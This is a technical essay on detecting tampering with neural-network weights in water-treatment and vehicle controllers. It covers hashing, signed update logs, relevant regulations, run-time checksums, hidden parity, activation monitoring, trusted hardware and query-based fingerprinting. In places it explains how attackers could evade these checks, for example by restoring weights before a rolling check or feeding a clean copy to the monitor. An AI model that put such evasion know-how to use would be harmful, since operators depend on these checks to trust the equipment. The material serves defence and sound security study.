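Hoque and colleagues reject hashing for models that keep learning in service, because such a model would need a new hash after every round of training. They call this computationally expensive and not feasible. They did not measure how much computation rehashing takes, but it is easy to estimate.

NVIDIA's catalogue lists a version of the language model Llama 3.1 with a size of 131.43 gigabytes, almost certainly far larger than any network that doses water or steers a car. One core of a modern processor can compute SHA-256 at several hundred megabytes per second. Assume only 200, which favours the objection:

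131,430 megabytes / 200 megabytes per second = 657 seconds, or about 11 minutes

Training a full Autopilot build takes 70,000 processor-hours, or 252 million processor-seconds. That is about 380,000 times as long as hashing the much larger language model takes. Hashing the language model would take as long as training Autopilot if it ran at about 520 bytes per second.

A full build is an extreme case, so this example uses the dosing network, assumed to have two hidden layers of 64 units each. Its 4,865 weights take up 19,460 bytes at 32 bits each. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, so one hundred passes through the 3,276 samples of the public water dataset would take about 9.6 billion operations. Hashing the trained weights would take fewer than a million.

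The objection is stronger for a network that adjusts its weights after every reading. One adjustment takes about 29,000 operations, so hashing would take perhaps twenty times as much computation as the learning. Hoque and colleagues would be right in relative terms. But the hash would still take only about a tenth of a millisecond, and the plant computes a dose at most once a minute. Even a processor a thousand times slower would finish the hash in about a tenth of a second.

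Computing power is therefore not a good reason to avoid hashing. Hoque and colleagues instead propose a watermark, which has the advantage of surviving further training, but this means it may also survive training by an intruder.

Human review is the more serious burden. If the network changes every minute, there are 1,440 versions a day. Hashing shows only that each version differs from the one before, so somebody has to decide which ones the plant accepts. At two hours per version, reviewing one day's changes would take 2,880 hours.

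### Deciding which new version is authorised

The most cautious option is to freeze the model and approve each new version. The controller runs fixed weights, while a copy on another computer learns from the same readings. Every few months, engineers compare the copy with the approved version on stored data, test it, sign it and install it. Between updates, any change to the running model is unauthorised, and an ordinary hash check can detect it. The drawback is that the running model can be out of date. If the river turns muddy in September and the next review is in December, the plant runs through the autumn on a network that hasn't learned from the change.

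Alternatively, the controller can keep learning while software logs and signs every update. Each log entry would hold the hash of the previous version, the hash of the training data, the time, and the hash of the new version. Sharif proposes a similar signed chain, running from the training data to the model's outputs. OpenSSF considered a file with one signed statement per line and noticed that someone could delete a line. If every entry contains the hash of the one before it, a missing line breaks the chain. An intruder could still cut off the most recent entries, so the software should also send the latest hash to a separate computer.

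This option's weakness is that signing is automatic. If an intruder feeds false turbidity readings to the training program, the program learns the wrong dose and the software signs the result as usual. The log proves where a version came from, but nobody has checked whether the version is good. The log is most useful after false data have been discovered. Once engineers know that the data from 3 to 9 October were false, they can find every version that used them and go back to the last one that did not. OpenSSF plans to do this across whole collections of models with GUAC, a program that maps how pieces of software depend on each other.

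A plant can also limit how much an update may change the model without a new approval. The limit should apply to the outputs, because changing a few weights can do more harm than changing nearly all of them. For the dosing network, engineers might store 500 past readings and accept an update only if no dose for these readings changes by more than 2 milligrams per litre. At an ordinary turbidity of 5, for which the approved network sets a dose of 37, the updated network could then set any dose from 35 to 39.

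The comparison must be with the version that a person last approved, not yesterday's. A rule that allows a change of half a milligram from one day to the next would permit a fall of 25 milligrams over 50 days, from 37 to 12, without any single update breaking it. Even a limit measured from the approved version covers only the stored readings, so a backdoor that responds to some other combination of pH and conductivity would pass.

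Freezing looks like the best choice in most plants for a network that controls equipment, because it is the only one of the three options in which a person has examined the exact weights that are running. A plant can shorten the delay by reviewing more often in seasons when the water changes quickly. Logging and limits make more sense for a forecast that advises staff, where being out of date may do more harm than a small error. They can also support a frozen model, because the copy that learns in the background also needs a record of its training data.

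### Changes of format that break the hash

Some changes give a model an entirely different hash while leaving its behaviour almost the same. One is storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32. Another is compiling the network, which translates it into instructions for a particular chip and often merges layers and reorders sums. Engineers may also prune the network, removing weights that contribute little, or save it in another file format.

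Lossless compression, such as zipping, is easy to deal with because unpacking restores every bit. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry group that develops records of where digital files come from, suggests that the manifest of an unpacked dataset list the compressed file as an ingredient. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits discards information that nobody can recover from the result, so no hash can show that the smaller file came from the larger one.

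The plant then has to approve and sign the converted model as a new version. NVIDIA does something similar in its catalogue. Its verification example is a pruned version of a network called DashCamNet, which has its own signature.

A signed statement that one model is a compressed form of another would help. The current OpenSSF format allows only one statement per file, so a model that went through many conversions could have a few files of weights and tens of files of signatures. OpenSSF intends version 2 to hold all such statements in a single file, but had not settled on a layout as of July 2026. The statement would still prove only that somebody vouched for the conversion.

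A plant can check a conversion by repeating it on an isolated computer with the same tools and comparing the hashes. This can fail with compilers that time several ways of doing each calculation on the chip and keep the fastest, because two runs on the same model can then give different files. With these compilers, engineers should convert the model once, approve the resulting file, and copy it to every device.

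### What the rules require

The most specific duties apply to the North American power grid. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, requires companies to verify the source and integrity of software before installing it on important grid systems. The requirement is currently Part 1.6 of standard CIP-010-4. In *Supply Chain Considerations*, Barragan of Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas, explains that it covers operating systems, firmware, commercial and open-source software, and security patches. Barragan also reports that supply chains are a focus of compliance work in 2026 because of worries about malicious software. *Software Integrity* (Ferris, 2024), also from Texas RE, lists hash values and digital signatures among the ways to verify integrity.

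FERC approved the successor, CIP-010-5, on 19 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2028, and companies may adopt it earlier, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). NERC's *CIP-010-5* still requires companies to verify software, but only where the supplier offers a way to do so. For the most important systems, companies must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. If a device cannot support this monitoring, the company may use an equally effective alternative. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for the exception and require companies to report when they use it.

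CIP-010-5 is less clear about neural networks. Its rules on authorising and monitoring changes apply to changes that alter a security control, such as a password rule or malware protection. New weights could change a load forecast completely without altering any such control. A company that counts the weights file as software would at least have to verify it before installing it, but the requirements on configuration changes do not mention models.

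UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a system for managing cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156 requires one for managing software updates. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer must record the software versions of every type-approved system together with data for validating their integrity, protect updates against tampering, and assess whether an update affects the approval. These duties would apply when a car downloads new weights for its steering network. The European Union applies both regulations to new cars, but the United States does not, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

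IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It binds a plant only where a contract or law refers to it. Part 4-2 comes closest to the start-up check described above. It requires controllers to verify the firmware, software and configuration data needed for start-up before using them. At higher security levels, controllers must also verify where these came from. CISA and its partners, whose own guidance is voluntary, say that international technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary computer systems rather than operational technology.

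The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts, including industrial controllers but not type-approved cars. It requires them to protect stored data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user did not authorise, and to report corruption. That wording is broad enough to include a model's weights and normalisation constants. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements from 11 December 2027.

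Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it does not prescribe hashes or signatures. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The earlier date applies to critical infrastructure (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The dosing network would count as high-risk only if it served as a safety component in the water supply.

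The AI Act also normally requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For models that keep learning, the 2024 text says that changes do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A plant's supplier could therefore have a limit such as 2 milligrams per litre assessed once and let the network learn within it.

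## Checking the weights while the controller runs

A start-up check covers the weights only when they are loaded, and a controller may then use the copy in memory for months. In that time, failing memory, a Rowhammer attack or an intruder who exploits a bug in the running software can change the copy without changing the file. An alteration could last most of a day even if the controller restarted every night and reloaded the approved weights, and a steering controller can't restart in traffic. The controller therefore has to check the weights in memory while it runs.

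### How long an alteration can go unseen

Suppose a car's steering network issues a command every 50 milliseconds and has about 11.7 million 8-bit weights, as many as ResNet-18. The network runs on its own chip, and the main processor has 1 millisecond free in each cycle to check the weights.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) report in *RADAR* that checking all of ResNet-18's weights with a simple checksum added 60 milliseconds to the time a simulated eight-core processor took to classify one picture. At that speed, the processor could check about 195,000 weights, or a sixtieth of the model, in 1 millisecond.

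cycles for a full pass = 60 ms / 1 ms = 60

longest delay = 60 × 50 ms = 3 seconds

If a weight changes just after the processor has checked it, the change goes undetected for 3 seconds, in which a car at 35 miles per hour travels 47 metres. The average delay is 1.5 seconds. In Zhao and colleagues' driving simulations, the hazard arrived an average of 3.6 seconds after the bit flips, so this check would often be in time, but not always, and only if the car reacted at once. The 3-second estimate is also optimistic, because Li and colleagues checked weights that the processor had already fetched to run the network, whereas a separate check has to fetch them itself.

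The delay grows quickly if the check is slower or gets less time. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a common error-detecting code, took 317 milliseconds in the same simulation.

| Controller | Check | Time for the whole model | Checked per cycle | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, 1 ms free in every 50 | Checksum | 60 ms | 1.7% | 3 s |
| Steering, 0.2 ms free in every 50 | Checksum | 60 ms | 0.3% | 15 s |
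| Steering, 1 ms free in every 50 | CRC | 317 ms | 0.3% | 16 s |
| Dosing, one dose a minute | SHA-256 | 0.1 ms | 100% | 1 min |

The dosing network is small enough for the plant to hash all of it just before calculating each dose. An altered weight could then spoil at most one dose, which the pump would deliver for a minute. The same hash should cover the eighteen normalisation constants, which add only 72 bytes.

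An intruder who knows the order of a rolling check can alter a part of the model just after it has been checked and restore it before its next check. Checking the parts in a random order makes this harder, although some parts may then go more than 3 seconds between checks. It is better to check each part whenever the processor fetches it for a calculation, so that no unchecked weight is used to compute a command. Li and colleagues designed their checksum for this. It lengthened ResNet-18's calculation by 1.8 per cent, but the controller's builder has to put the check inside the software or chip that runs the network.

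### Checksums and keyed codes

RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups, flips the signs of some weights according to a secret key, adds up each group and reduces the total to two bits. For example, if a group contains the weights 20, −7, 33 and 12, and the key flips only the second, the total is 20 + 7 + 33 + 12 = 72. The program divides the total by 128, rounds down and keeps the remainder after division by 4, which here is 0. It stores that value in on-chip memory, where Rowhammer cannot alter it, and repeats the calculation whenever the processor fetches the group.

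Flipping the highest bit of the first weight turns 20 into −108, and the total falls to −56. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives −1, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the check raises an alarm. An attacker might try to hide this by also flipping the highest bit of −7, which turns it into 121. The two changes would cancel in a plain sum, but with the secret sign change the new total is −184. The remainder is then 2, so the check still raises an alarm. Each group's weights also come from scattered places in the layer, so an attacker cannot easily tell which weights share a total.

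With 512 weights in a group, the summaries for ResNet-18 take up 5.6 kilobytes. In attacks of ten chosen bit flips, the method detected 9.6 on average, and detecting one is enough to raise an alarm. But the method depends on attackers preferring to flip the highest bit, because it can miss smaller changes. If a weight changes from 20 to 21, the total rises from 72 to 73 and the summary stays the same. Missing such changes matters more for a dosing network than for an image classifier, because many of them could add up to a plausible wrong dose.

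Li and colleagues also repair the damage by setting every weight in a failed group to zero, which brought ResNet-18 from 0.18 per cent accuracy back to about 61 per cent. In the dosing network, zeroing one group of 512 would erase more than a tenth of the weights and produce a network that nobody had approved.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) uses a short hash instead of a sum, so low bits count as much as high ones. The hash relies on a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in shuffled order. The program starts with a one-byte running value and goes through the layer's 8-bit weights in a secret order. At each step it XORs the running value with the next weight (giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match) and looks up the result in the table to get the new running value. The final value is the layer's hash.

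The hash always changes if exactly one weight has changed, because the table never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the difference persists through every later step. If two or more weights have changed, a later change can cancel an earlier one, which happens by chance one time in 256.

To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers in which a change would do the most harm. It estimates the harm by multiplying each weight by the rate at which the network's error grows as that weight changes. Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six image classifiers 50 times, and hashing one to five layers was enough to detect every attack. A check took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds on an embedded board, and the classifiers took 59 to 241 milliseconds to run on the same board's graphics processor.

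There were no false alarms because the hash of unchanged weights never changes. The perfect detection rate is less certain to hold against other attacks. The attack in the tests targeted the most damaging bits and did not try to avoid the checked layers, even though the attacker in the paper's threat model knows which layers those are. An attacker who needs only a moderate error could alter an unchecked layer. The dosing network has only three layers, so the plant can check them all.

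A one-in-256 chance of passing the check by luck is too high against a determined attacker, even if it is small for accidental changes. A message authentication code, a longer hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute, makes a successful guess practically impossible. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard circuit that sits between a chip and its memory and checks such codes as the weights arrive. The chip may start calculating before the check finishes, but the circuit holds back the results until a 128-bit code for each block of 16,384 weights has passed. On a language model with half a billion weights, this added 0.41 per cent to the running time, against 1.95 per cent for a more conventional arrangement. The circuit is a tested design for language-model chips, so a plant could not add it to a controller it already owns.

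### Parity hidden inside the weights

These methods need separate storage for their reference values, and error-correcting memory needs it for its extra bits, called parity bits. *SANAI* hides the parity bits inside the weights, so the model stays the same size.

The software finds the most sensitive layers by flipping bits in one layer at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. In those layers, it computes parity bits for groups of 12 weights, using the four highest bits of each weight, or 48 bits per group. It stores the parity bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes have little effect on accuracy. A secret key determines how the weights are grouped and how to read the hidden bits. When the controller reads the weights, the software recovers the parity bits and uses them to correct the high bits.

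Together, the data bits and their parity form a codeword, and the code can repair up to 12 wrong bits in each codeword. If 12 per cent of all bits in the sensitive layers are wrong but the parity is intact, a codeword has 48 × 0.12 = 5.8 errors on average, and the chance of more than 12 is about 1 in 290. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the average is 9.6, and about 15 per cent of codewords have too many errors to repair.

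The experiments roughly match this calculation. At a 12 per cent error rate, a protected ResNet-18 trained on small images was 93.1 per cent accurate, against 95.1 per cent with no errors. The layers carrying the parity had no errors in these tests. When they had errors at the same rate, accuracy was 89.3 per cent, still far above the unprotected network's 10.8 per cent.

A 12 per cent error rate means that roughly one bit in eight is wrong, so the figure matters mainly for chips that run at very low voltage to save power. Plant staff should replace memory with that many errors. An attacker flips far fewer bits but concentrates them, which can put more errors in a codeword than the code can repair. *SANAI* tested a lighter code, which repairs up to four errors per codeword, by flipping 500 chosen bits in ResNet-18. When each codeword covered neighbouring weights, 22 codewords had more than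 four errors, and accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent. When the key scattered the weights among codewords, none had more than three errors, and accuracy was 94.9 per cent. The same number of flips still ruined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, because only a tenth of its weights were protected.

*SANAI* also includes a small circuit that checks weights on their way to the calculation. The circuit adds 0.41 per cent to the area of the test chip and does not slow it down, but it only detects errors, which software must then correct. The team designed two versions.

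Design A takes 16 weights at a time, computes 14 parity bits from the seven upper bits of each, and hides the parity bits in the weights' lowest bits. It detected all 70,192 single-bit flips, whichever bit changed. The 0.41 per cent figure is for this design.

Design B gives each of 16 weights a secret plus or minus sign, adds them up, divides the total by 64 and records whether the rounded result is odd or even. Flipping a weight's sign bit changes the weight by exactly 128, which moves the result by two and leaves the record unchanged. Design B therefore misses every flip of a single sign bit, and Galil and colleagues ruined a large classifier with two flips of this kind. Design B catches every flip of the next bit down, but only half of the flips in the bit below that.

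A plant using hidden parity would have to embed it before approval, because embedding changes the low bits and therefore the file's hash. It should also log each correction, since an unlogged repair would conceal an attack or a failing memory chip. Unauthorised retraining might pass the software's check, because the hidden parity survived ten rounds of further training at ordinary settings and the code covers only the upper bits of the sensitive layers. The dosing network hardly needs hidden parity, since a complete spare copy at 8 bits per weight would take up less than 5 kilobytes.

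### Monitoring the network's activity

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *SANAI*, monitors activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. It never reads the weights. Before deployment, the researchers run the approved network on sample inputs and record statistics for every layer, such as the average and spread of the activations and the share near zero. They also run altered copies and train a small classifier to distinguish them from the approved network. During operation, counters on the chip collect the same statistics, and the classifier compares them with those recorded before deployment.

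If the classifier raises an alarm, the system finds the layers that differ most from their profiles and replaces any weight far outside a layer's normal range with that layer's average. This repair raised the accuracy of one attacked ResNet-18 from 0.1 to 67.4 per cent, close to its original 69.8, but raised that of a language model only from 22 to 27 per cent. Even a successful repair produces weights that nobody approved, so reloading the reference model would be better for a controller.

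The detection rate reached 98 per cent on image classifiers and ranged from 74 to 95 per cent on language models. It depended strongly on which part of a 32-bit weight had changed.

| Bits flipped | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Monitoring slowed the networks by about 10 per cent, so a 40-millisecond steering calculation would take 44 milliseconds. With only 20 counters, the slowdown fell to about 6 per cent and detection was 93.6 per cent. The detection figures come from a software version that combines three large classifiers, but the size and energy estimates are for a much smaller network that would run on the chip. Rahaman and colleagues do not report the smaller network's detection rate separately.

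The false alarms would be a serious problem in a plant. If the dosing system ran this check once a minute with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, staff would get about 43 false alarms a day. They could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but waiting lengthens the delay and helps little if the cause of the false alarms lasts for hours.

Changes in the water can alter a network's activations even when its weights are intact, because activations are calculated from the sensor readings. A hash or a parity check reads only stored bits, so the water doesn't affect its result. After the storm in the earlier example, turbidity reached 9 and its scaled value 1.43, well above anything in training. Suppose that half of the first layer's activations are zero in ordinary water but only a third are zero in water this muddy. Rahaman and colleagues found that bit flips also reduced the share of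 activations near zero, so by that statistic an unaltered network in a storm would look like an attacked one. A new coagulant or a sensor replacement could have a similar effect.

The *BARE-AI* tests do not show how often this would happen. Rahaman and colleagues trained the detector on one collection of images and tested it on others. Its accuracy averaged 94.8 per cent, and it missed 4.6 per cent of attacks, which is good evidence that it can still recognise an attack when the images change. But they give no false alarm rates for those tests, and they leave the effect of harmless changes in the data to future work. They also did not test a network that reads plant sensors. A plant could record separate profiles for each season and operating mode, but it would have no profile for conditions that had not occurred before.

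Activation monitoring might detect an attack that weight checks miss. If an attacker changes the program but leaves the weights alone, as in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, every weight check passes, but the activations might still look wrong. The *BARE-AI* experiments altered only weights, so this remains to be tested. For now, it makes more sense to stop the controller when a hash check fails and to investigate when activations are unusual.

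### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

The check also needs protection, because an intruder who controls the operating system can switch it off, replace its reference values or feed it a clean copy of the weights. Stuxnet similarly showed engineers a clean copy of a controller's program when they read it back. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Aegis* that run-time checks such as HASHTAG need a separate, trusted process to monitor the model constantly, which ordinary commercial devices do not offer.

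Some processors can run such a process in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. In ARM's version, TrustZone, the chip runs programs in either a secure or a non-secure state. Ordinary software runs in the non-secure state and cannot read or write the memory reserved for the secure state. It can call secure functions only through fixed entry points. A program in the secure state could hold the secret key and reference hashes and check the weights.

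*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses TrustZone to protect a check on a controller's behaviour. Its example is an anti-lock braking system, which controls how much a wheel slips. Secure code receives the sensor readings first and passes them to the ordinary controller. It then checks that the controller answers on time and that wheel slip stays between two curves that converge towards the target value. If either check fails, a second controller that the attacker cannot reach takes over.

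The check and the switching between states took 502 microseconds per cycle, or 27 with a table of precomputed values. The brake's cycle lasts 5,000 microseconds, so both versions fit. In simulated attacks, detection took between 0.18 and 0.88 seconds, and the largest changes were the quickest to detect. Without an attack, a car needed 62.9 metres to slow from 126 to 18 kilometres per hour. The worst attack added 27.8 metres to that distance, but only 1.0 metre when *CyFence* was running.

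These results assume that the secure code and the sensor data arriving over the car's network can be trusted. Longari and colleagues also derive the two curves from the formula for a simple controller with three adjustable numbers, whose behaviour engineers can predict. A neural network has no such formula, so engineers would have to set suitable limits another way. An attack that stays within the curves goes undetected. Longari and colleagues consider this harmless because the brakes still work, but a dose that is a third too low could stay within any reasonable limits and still leave the water cloudy.

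The designers kept the controller itself out of the secure area because more code there makes the area harder to verify, and they give machine-learning controllers as an example. For a neural network, hashing the weights from the secure area would work better than running the network there, because the hashing program stays short however large the network is.

Remote attestation lets a utility check a controller from a distance. A computer at the utility sends the controller a random number. Trusted code in the controller hashes the weights, constants and program in memory, then signs the hash and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The utility verifies the signature and compares the hash with the approved value. An intruder cannot reuse an earlier answer because each request contains a new number.

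The approved value must match the model as it is stored in memory, which may differ from the file if the software rearranges weights on loading. The trusted code must also be able to read that memory directly. If the weights are on a graphics processor and the trusted code relies on ordinary software to fetch them, an intruder who controls that software can supply a clean copy. TrustZone only keeps the two states apart, so attestation also requires the manufacturer to install a key and the code that uses it.

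Attestation, like any other check, is hard to schedule. With daily reports, an alteration can go unseen for almost a day, but more frequent reports leave less time for control. At 200 megabytes per second, hashing the steering network takes about 58 milliseconds, which is longer than its control cycle, so the controller would have to hash it in pieces. An intruder might then restore the original weights in each piece just before the controller hashes it.

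The hardware need not be expensive. Longari and colleagues used a low- to mid-range development board. But ARM announced TrustZone for small control chips only in 2015, and many plants run controllers older than that. Adding TrustZone to an older controller means replacing the processor and retesting the device. Newer devices may have a suitable chip but lack the keys or trusted software, which the owner often cannot install. Many plants also block connections from the control network to the outside, so a utility would need a computer inside each plant to request and check the reports.

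Even modern boards for running neural networks can lack simpler protections such as error-correcting memory. Wang and colleagues give NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier as an example. A plant can most easily ask for error-correcting memory, a protected area and attestation when it buys the computer that will run its network.

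## Testing a model through its inputs and outputs

If a supplier hosts the dosing network on its own computers, the utility cannot check the file or the memory. It can still send test queries and compare the answers with those of the reference model.

Many alterations barely affect a model's answers to ordinary inputs, so testing it with stored readings from the plant can miss them. In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) altered a traffic-sign classifier so that it misread stop signs but still recognised other signs. Testing it with two ordinary photographs exposed the change in only 10.6 per cent of trials. They therefore computed test queries, called sensitive samples, for which the network's answer depends as strongly as possible on its weights.

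### Finding inputs that react to the weights

Write the network as y = f(W, x), where x is the input, W is the list of weights and y is the answer, which may consist of several numbers. Suppose somebody changes the weights by an unknown amount Δw. The checker wants the input for which the answer changes most:

maximise ‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²

The double bars with the square mean that the checker squares the change in each output and adds up the results. If Δw is small, a first-order expansion gives the change in output number i:

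f_i(W + Δw, x) − f_i(W, x) ≈ g_i(x) · Δw

Here g_i(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. It has one entry for each weight, equal to the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The dot means multiplying each entry by the change in its weight and adding up the products.

The checker does not know Δw and so cannot calculate this sum, but a longer gradient usually means a larger change. He and colleagues treat the squared change as proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Strictly, this holds only on average. If every weight changes by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared change is σ²‖g_i(x)‖². Adding up over all outputs gives the sensitivity of an input:

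S(x) = ‖g_1(x)‖² + ‖g_2(x)‖² + … + ‖g_r(x)‖²

For example, a dosing network with one weight, w, and an offset, b, might set the dose to b + w × t, where t is the scaled turbidity, b is 10 and w is 40. Raising w by one raises the dose by t, and raising b by one raises it by 1, so the gradient is (t, 1) and the sensitivity is t² + 1. The sensitivity is 1.01 for clear water (t = 0.1) and 2 for the muddiest water (t = 1). If someone lowers w from 40 to 38, the dose falls by 0.2 milligrams per litre in the clear water and by 2 in the muddiest water, so the muddy reading is the better query.

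Even a sensitive query can miss an alteration. If someone lowers w by 2 and raises b by 1, the dose changes by 1 − 2t, which is zero at t = 0.5. A query there returns the approved dose, although its sensitivity is 1.25. A query at either t = 0 or t = 1 would reveal the change.

In a real network, a program has to search for sensitive inputs. It starts from a real input, finds the direction in which S rises fastest and takes a small step that way. If a value leaves the permitted range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, but sensor readings need more complicated limits. The program repeats this up to 1,000 times, but stops earlier if the input has moved too far from the real one, because the query should still look like ordinary data. Generating a query took 3.2 seconds on average with one graphics processor.

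In one test on a single-layer face classifier, the search brightened the pictures and pushed many pixels to 255. The dosing example behaves the same way because its sensitivity is highest at the top of the range.

He and colleagues calculated the gradient only for the weights in the network's last layer. They argue that every existing attack must change that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. But the bit flips described earlier can hit any layer, and in the dosing network the last layer has only 65 of the 4,865 weights. An alteration to the other layers might change the answers, but the test inputs would not have been chosen to reveal it. For such a small network, the checker can easily include every weight in the calculation.

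### Covering the network with a few queries

In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. The next layer multiplies that zero by a weight, so changing the weight does not change the answer for that input. A query therefore cannot test the weights that lead out of units that output zero for that query.

He and colleagues deal with this by generating a pool of 100 sensitive samples and choosing a few that together activate as many units as possible. The program starts with the sample that activates the most units, then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most units not yet covered until it has enough samples. This does not always find the best set, but finding that set would take far too long for a large network.

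For a large face classifier, ten queries chosen this way activated 3,296 of the 4,096 units that the team tracked. Someone could change the weights leading out of the other 800 without affecting the answers to these queries.

### What the tests found

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, by He, Zhang and Lee, is the published version of the work and covers four alterations. A face classifier received a backdoor. A traffic-sign classifier was altered in two ways, once to misread stop signs as any other sign and once to misread them as a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour. A network that sorted small images into ten categories had its weights compressed from 32 bits to 8. The team counted an alteration as caught if the top label changed for at least one query. The table gives the share of trials in which the queries caught each alteration, rounded to two decimal places.

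| Alteration | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries | 5 queries | 8 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, backdoor | 94.07% | 99.78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signs, stop misread as anything | 87.74% | 99.96% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Signs, stop misread as speed limit | 97.80% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small images, compressed | 51.07% | 84.44% | 95.28% | 99.17% | 99.96% |

Eight queries were enough to detect every alteration in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. Compression was the hardest to detect, probably because it changes every weight only slightly and the team had retrained the compressed network to keep its accuracy.

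The team lists one altered network for each of the four attacks, and the percentages come from drawing different queries 10,000 times. These rates show that the choice of queries hardly matters against those four networks, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of alteration. In the 2018 version, the team also added random noise to 1 per cent of the weights of the single-layer face classifier, and the queries detected more than 95 per cent of those changes.

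He and colleagues report no false alarms, because an unaltered network gave the same answer every time. But an authorised update also changes the answers, so the utility has to compute new queries for each approved version. The method therefore suits a frozen model better than one that keeps learning.

The method also assumes that the customer has the original network. If the supplier never hands over the weights, the customer can still record the network's outputs at approval and compare later outputs with them. This would reveal any change since approval that affects the recorded outputs. But the customer would need the supplier's help to calculate sensitive samples.

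Queries sent as raw readings can also reveal changes outside the weights. A single ordinary query would have exposed the misplaced decimal point in the earlier example, but only if it went through the normalisation step. When the controller is in use, the software must stop the answers to test queries from reaching the pump.

### How much each answer tells the checker

Some hosted models return only a label, while others return a probability for every category. The next table shows how often a single sensitive sample detected an alteration in the 2018 tests for each form of output.

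| Answer | Faces, backdoor | Signs, stop misread as anything | Small images, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label only | 94.1% | 87.7% | 50.3% |
| Top three labels in order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All probabilities, one decimal place | 99.8% | 88.8% | 54.1% |
| All probabilities, two decimal places | 100% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

Three ranked labels are better for detecting alterations than a full list of probabilities because the probabilities are rounded. When a classifier is nearly certain, it gives one category a probability close to 1 and the rest close to 0. After rounding, these numbers look the same before and after the alteration, but the order of the second and third labels can still change. A customer who can influence the contract should therefore ask for unrounded probabilities.

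The dosing network is easier to check because it returns a dose instead of a label, and the derivation above maximises the change in the output itself. In the simplified network, lowering w from 40 to 39.9 reduces the dose for the muddiest water by 0.1 milligrams per litre. The checker can see this change if the supplier reports doses to two decimal places, but not if it rounds them to whole milligrams. The checker should also read the dose before the local controller caps it at 60. Otherwise, if the approved network gives 70 and the altered one gives 65, the checker will see 60 for both.

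### Queries near a boundary

A tester who sees only the model's chosen label cannot detect even a large change in the scores unless it changes which category scores highest. Later methods therefore look for inputs near a decision boundary, where two or more categories have almost equal scores.

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) finds such inputs without using the network's weights. It trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one condenses an image into a short code and the other rebuilds the image from that code. It changes the code of a real image until the classifier gives the rebuilt image a different label. It then makes many images from codes close to that point, so that they fall just on either side of the boundary, and keeps those that look natural.

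The team tested *PublicCheck* on a ResNet-18 model trained on the small images in CIFAR-10. They had compressed the model by removing 20 per cent of its weights, which changed its accuracy by less than 2 per cent. Two *PublicCheck* queries detected the compression 98 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent for two sensitive samples and less than 10 per cent for two ordinary images.

Wang and colleagues suggest that sensitive samples do worse here because compression removes weights that hardly affect the network's output, while the samples react mainly to the other weights. The comparison may not be entirely fair, though. The 84.4 per cent figure is the same one He and colleagues published for their own compressed network, which had seven layers and weights rounded to 8 bits. Wang and colleagues say they used the same settings for both methods, but if they took the figure from the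 earlier paper, the two methods were tested on different networks and different kinds of compression.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, question the value of creating test queries without the model's weights. The owner normally has the weights, and a model that the checker can only query may already have been altered, which would make the recorded answers wrong from the start. However, a utility that never receives the weights may have no other option, and it should record the answers as soon as it has approved the model.

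Their own method uses the weights and places queries where several categories meet. It starts from a real image and adjusts it until a chosen number of categories, K, have nearly equal probabilities. It does this by maximising the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p × log p, which is highest when they are all equal. If an alteration is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction, the expected sensitivity at a K-way tie is log K, which rises from 0.69 for two categories to 2.30 for ten. Intuitively, if ten categories are tied and an alteration changes every score slightly at random, the category that originally ranked first stays first only about one time in ten.

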